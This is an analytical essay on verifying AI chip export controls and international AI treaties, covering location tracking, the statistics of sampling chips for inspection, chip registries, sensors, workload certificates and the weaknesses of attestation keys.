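NVIDIA changed its position on November 30, 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate. It announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use the software, so that Commerce could audit the identities and locations of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that NVIDIA would also check customers' sites after delivery.

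The existing coverage is less than a quarter of the estimated number of smuggled chips, and presumably includes mostly customers with little to hide. NVIDIA has not said what happens to companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A future Company-1 might install the software, pass the first checks and then disconnect the servers. NVIDIA could respond by refusing further sales, which would have mattered in the Supermicro case because the orders continued for two years.

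### Whether the technology is ready

The bill's sponsors have said since May 2025 that the necessary technology exists, and some evidence supports them. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that researchers have demonstrated delay checks on H100s. IAPS judged that a software version would be feasible and relatively cheap.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. A demonstration on a few cooperative machines doesn't show that the system would work on chips owned by people trying to defeat it. Nobody has published a test of that kind on a large fleet.

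Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of the industry's views. According to Infobae's report of the interview, NVIDIA's representatives privately told Foster that they could of course do what the bill required. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA has neither confirmed nor denied it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account deserves some caution. The November announcement is better evidence, because NVIDIA is unlikely to have promised location data for government audits if it could not produce any. But the announcement is evidence only that NVIDIA can track chips whose owners cooperate.

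CSET's 2026 assessment is the most useful comparison of the options. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

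The consistency of this result is impressive, but the scenarios all come from one model and share its assumptions. Feldgoise says that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET recommends letting companies choose any method that meets the four criteria and using physical inspections for follow-up. That would be stricter than Huizenga's amendment in at least one respect, because an inventory alone could satisfy the amendment, but CSET found inventory software not secure enough.

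Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* correctly argues that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for a firm with ties to China. More precise timing wouldn't distinguish these cases. That is a reason to have separate rules on remote access, which Commerce issued in November 2026. Location is still worth tracking because Company-1's alleged scheme depended on physically moving the servers.

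### What foreign buyers fear

Buyers outside the United States may worry that tools for locating chips will later be used to control them. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). About two weeks later, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Those devices were in the shipments, not in the chips' circuitry, but that may not reassure worried customers.

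The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that fears of government surveillance are unfounded because companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is hard to reconcile with Huizenga's amendment, which would let Commerce keep its own record of where every covered chip is and who uses it. Foreign data centres would be right to expect that the US government could obtain their chips' locations.

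The fear of a remote off switch has less support in the bill. Under the amendment, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area. However, this wording does not permanently ban such mechanisms, and Congress could change it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require operators of advanced processors to have licences and each processor to verify its licence before connecting. A foreign government deciding whether to build its AI infrastructure on American chips would have to consider that proposal as well as the current act.

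## Checking hardware between governments that do not trust each other

The Chip Security Act would have the United States check chips that American companies designed. Under an AI treaty between rivals, such as the United States and China, each side would need to check machines that the other side owns and may have designed or manufactured. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to examine how this could work.

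They consider rules for AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. For example, a treaty might require developers to test, before releasing a model widely, whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. The chips' owner would declare what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to verify that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there were no hidden data centres. Anyone trying to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks.

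### Which checks need trustworthy chips

Baker and colleagues group the main checks into six layers. Each layer, if it worked fully, could cover all four points by itself.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Does it rely on security features in the owner's AI chips? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Records that the chips sign | Yes | Flaws in the chips and distrust of their makers |
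| Network taps | Data passing between chips | No | Huge data rates; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | No | Readings are an imprecise guide to computation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | No | Loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Staff who give something away | No | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying | No | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

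Identity certificates, firmware measurements and attestation all belong to the first layer. In principle, this layer can provide the most information, because the chips can record exactly which code and data they processed, while inspectors using the other layers have to infer this from outside.

Security features in chips often fail. Intel counted 55 new vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers cannot patch most flaws in finished silicon, so one design flaw could require replacing millions of chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

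The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, so a large violation would probably involve many people who could reveal it. A government could still pick a small, loyal team, and the team it needs may shrink as AI does more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. That research had little funding when they wrote. They cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for related work in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the total is about 0.01% of the $120 billion replacement bill.

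### When the other side designed the chip

Hardware security researchers often assume that a chip's designer is honest but its manufacturer might not be. A government inspecting a rival's chips may have to distrust both, which undermines most of what a normal buyer relies on.

A hostile designer could sign malicious firmware and publish reference values to match. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's signing authority and giving it to a verifier named in the treaty. The two sides could also produce their own reference values by jointly simulating a correct startup on a system that protects both sides' secrets.

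The circuits are harder to check, because inspectors would have to show both that the finished chip matches the design and that the design contains no backdoor. To check the match, they could take apart a random sample of chips, much as TechInsights took apart Huawei's processor. TechInsights only needed to recognise a foundry's process, but treaty inspectors would need to compare the circuits with the layout that the designer disclosed. They would then work back from the layout to a circuit diagram and check that against the code in which the engineers wrote the design.

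Baker and colleagues list this last comparison as an unsolved research problem. An alternative is to rerun the software that turned the code into a layout, but this can require 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design, and the software may produce a different layout each time.

Finding a backdoor in the design itself requires tests, attempts by experts to break it, and, ideally, mathematical proofs about how the circuits behave. Proofs are more practical for a small design, which is a good reason to put the security functions in a separate module with a public design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, and concentrate the checks there. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the module actually controls the rest of the chip.

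The designer would have to reveal valuable secrets for any of this to work. Baker and colleagues point out that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, so disclosure may do less harm than it seems. A company would probably still worry about revealing the secrets it has left.

Inspectors could also watch the chips being made. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals. Even if inspectors missed a secret alteration under a microscope, one of those people could report it.

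### How many chips to open

Inspectors can't take apart every chip, because the examination destroys it. If a share $p$ of the chips is altered and inspectors examine $n$ chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a fraction $p$ of chips has been altered, the chance that a random sample of $n$ chips contains no altered ones is $(1 - p)^n$. If 1% of chips are altered, a sample of 300 has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of including at least one altered chip.

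| Share of chips altered | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Value of the destroyed chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $900 million |

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 samples work about as well for 4 million chips as for 100,000 if the same share is altered. But a government that cheats needs a certain number of altered chips, so a country with more chips can hide the same violation more easily. If a secret project needs 5,000 altered chips, they make up 5% of a fleet of 100,000, and 59 samples give a 95% chance of finding one. In a fleet of 4 million they make up only 0.125%, and inspectors need about 2,400 samples for the same chance.

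The formula also holds only if the inspectors choose at random from all the chips. If the owner picks the sample, or learns early enough which chips the inspectors want, it can hand over sound ones. Inspectors should therefore draw serial numbers from a complete list and take custody of the chips immediately. Chips missing from the list cannot be selected, however large the sample is.

The other assumption is that an examiner who opens an altered chip will see the alteration. If the examiner recognises it only a fraction $s$ of the time, the chance of success falls to $1 - (1 - ps)^n$. With 1% of chips altered and 300 samples, the chance is 78% when $s$ is one half and 26% when $s$ is one tenth. If the comparison also wrongly flagged 1% of sound chips, 300 samples from an honest country would produce about three false accusations.

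One proposal for speeding up the work makes this second assumption much less safe. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and stripping them one by one is slow, so Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use many copies of the chip and examine a different layer in each. But if an alteration shows in only one layer out of 100, an inspector who examines one layer of an altered chip has a 1% chance of seeing it. In the example where 1% of chips are altered, 300 samples would then reveal the alteration only about 3% of the time. The shortcut does work for a change that affects every chip of a model, because 100 copies are enough to cover every layer.

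The most important threat may be a backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging, which spreads through a whole production run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that even a government with excellent laboratories couldn't realistically modify thousands of finished chips one at a time. When a whole run is altered, nearly every sampled chip contains the backdoor, so a large sample adds little. Comparing the chips with one another won't reveal it either, since they all match. To find it, inspectors need a trustworthy design to compare the chips with and the skill to notice a difference.

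### Registries and the chips nobody has listed

A registry could supply the complete list of chips that sampling needs. It would give each AI chip a unique identifier and record its movements from the factory to its destruction. Ansari rates a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and rates physical inspection as deployable now.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight treaty proposals. Seven included a registry of chip locations and six included tracking of chip production, but only three included inspections of the fabs. Without fab inspections, a registry's first entry for each chip is the supplier's own statement. A manufacturer could leave out a batch, and the later records would still be consistent with each other.

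Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. In the worst case, a treaty could halt production at any fab that inspectors can't monitor. They deliberately leave out politics, which is a large omission here because a halt would require the cooperation of the governments that depend on those fabs.

Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.4 million or so to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

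A treaty would require owners to declare these chips when it took effect, but a government planning to cheat would leave some undeclared. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Half a million undeclared chips could fill 50 sites of that size or a larger number of smaller ones. A registry would therefore provide much better evidence about chips made after the treaty than about those made before it.

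Baker and colleagues also propose checking the registry by sampling. Inspectors would verify the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips throughout the chips' lives, and could exempt people who own only a few. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that document checks, site inspections and signal-delay tests for exported chips would be a useful trial for later international agreements. The trial would be easier than verifying such an agreement in one respect, because American officials can usually count on help from the American company that designed the chip.

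### Inspectors' own instruments

Inspectors who distrust a chip can install their own equipment around it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include measurements from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe two main kinds of equipment for this, network taps and analog sensors, both of which could work with existing chips.

A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers, so that inspectors can check whether it fits the declared work. At 100 gigabytes per second, the copied data would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it arrived. Connections between individual GPUs are faster still, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the server. Encrypted traffic would be useless to inspectors unless the owner shared the keys.

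Sensors are simpler, but their readings are harder to interpret. Depending on the task and the quality of the software, an AI chip may use less than 1% of its theoretical computing capacity or about 90%, and its power use isn't a precise measure of how many calculations it performs. Inspectors could look for work that takes longer than expected. If a declared training run should take 10 days on a cluster but takes 15, up to a third of the cluster's time may have gone to something else. Inefficient software could also explain the delay, so Baker and colleagues suggest offering honest owners technical help to improve it.

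The inspected country would worry that these instruments were spying on it. The proposed solution is that both sides agree on one simple, public design and the owner takes apart a random sample of the devices. The sampling formula applies here too, with the owner now doing the checking. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors could read them on site under the owner's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors do with their equipment at nuclear facilities.

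To rerun parts of a declared job, inspectors would also need a small computing cluster that both sides trusted. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, while the owner controlled the room and everything that left it. If the job runs only on chips that the owner's country designed, the inspectors would again have to rely on hardware they may not trust. They could ask the owner to convert the code for other hardware, but simulating the original chip in software would be around 10,000 times as expensive as using it, according to one interviewee.

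Making this equipment would be a large manufacturing project. Precise measurements might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions of devices in total. Using one per server rack would be much cheaper but would leave more room for undeclared work.

### Tying a training run to particular chips

The on-chip layer's most ambitious tool is the hardware-backed workload certificate, a signed record of what a group of chips did. For a training run, it would work roughly like this:

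1. The chips start with system software that inspectors have approved, and a security feature called secure boot stops them from starting with anything else.
2. The owner loads a job and declares where the model, the code and the training data are.
3. The system software checks the declaration against what the chips actually process, or logs enough data for inspectors to check it later.
4. The system software signs the result with a key inside the chip.

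The third step is the hardest, because an owner could disguise a forbidden model as harmless data. Baker and colleagues sketch possible checks but treat the general problem as unsolved.

An owner might also mix approved chips with chips that keep no records, and run the forbidden work on the latter. To prevent this, the approved chips could work only with chips that have a valid certificate. Alternatively, the cluster's main processor could list every chip's identity in the workload certificate, so that additions and omissions would show up.

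Inspectors also need to know that they have seen all the certificates. A chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 41 and the owner hands over 40, one is missing. Inspectors could also add up the computing time that the certificates cover. A declared cluster of 10,000 chips that runs for 30 days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 6.5 million, the missing time is equivalent to about 970 chips running for the full 30 days.

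A limited version of such a record already exists. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype from the company Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. A developer uses AICert to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. A TPM measures the machine's software as it starts, then links the training procedure, the data and the finished model in a record. Anyone with the data can check it against that record.

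AICert worked only for fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outsider had audited it, and it couldn't detect data poisoned to corrupt the model. It also used a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider supplies in software, so the "irrefutable proof" that Aguirre and Millet advertise depends on trusting Microsoft. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) says AICert gives strong evidence of the machine's starting state but only a coarse view of what happens during training.

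Their own prototype uses no special hardware. The training runs on a locked-down platform that hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the record. The developer can't run any other code on the platform. The platform's operator becomes the root of trust. That could work for a regulator and a company, but two rival governments would first have to agree on an operator.

If inspectors open a sample of GPUs and find a backdoor in dies from one production lot, records of chip origin could help them identify the training runs that used the suspect chips. The workload certificates would have to list each GPU, and the manufacturer's records would have to link each GPU to its lot. Without that link, the inspectors would have to doubt every run on that model of GPU. They could also use the lot numbers to make sure their samples covered every fab. Knowing the chips' origin wouldn't show whether the training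 followed the rules, and inspectors would still have to trust the manufacturer's lot numbers.

### When the inspected party owns the machine

Signed records can be trusted only if the signing keys stay secret. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that attestation requires a chip to keep a private key secret, whereas secure boot requires it to protect a public key from being overwritten. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical possession of a fully updated machine can extract its attestation keys, and that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation (SecurityWeek, 2025).

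Both processor makers responded that they had never promised their products would resist such attacks. AMD (2025) said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection, and Intel (2025) said the finding did not change its existing position. AMD applies this limit somewhat flexibly, since in December 2025 it released fixes for a different problem that also required physical access (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). But a treaty can't depend on companies voluntarily fixing problems they consider out of scope.

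Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says that owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. This advice is reasonable for a company renting servers from a large cloud provider, which has guards and a reputation to protect. In a treaty inspection, however, the guards work for the party under suspicion. Because that party has physical access to its own machines, proving that it controls one also proves that it had the opportunity to extract the attestation key.

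Revocation helps only if someone learns that a key was stolen. A cloud provider that discovers a theft can report it, and the chipmaker can then revoke the certificate. A government that copies the keys from its own machines has no reason to report it, and inspectors can't distinguish a signature made with a copied key from one made by the original machine. If inspectors suspected every machine of a certain model, they could revoke all the keys, but would then have no attestation from those machines. New keys in the same hardware would be equally exposed if the owner still had unsupervised access.

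Inspectors would therefore have to protect the machines physically before trusting their signatures. They could put servers in enclosures that show whether they have been opened, watch them with cameras and check a random sample of the seals. An owner could have copied the old keys years before the treaty, so inspectors would need to seal the machines first and then install new keys.

Ansari recommends this kind of standard, under which tampering may be possible but leaves evidence, and compares it to the IAEA's approach. But Ansari rates attestation that could withstand a hostile government as needing research, and estimates that the least mature treaty tools would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If the work had begun when Ansari wrote in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

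A cruder option, switching the chips off, is available sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine inspectors, cameras and mechanisms in the chips. Where these couldn't provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Inspectors can check this with a power meter and a seal, without trusting the chip's designer, its firmware or its keys. But the owner loses the use of the chips, even for work the treaty allows.
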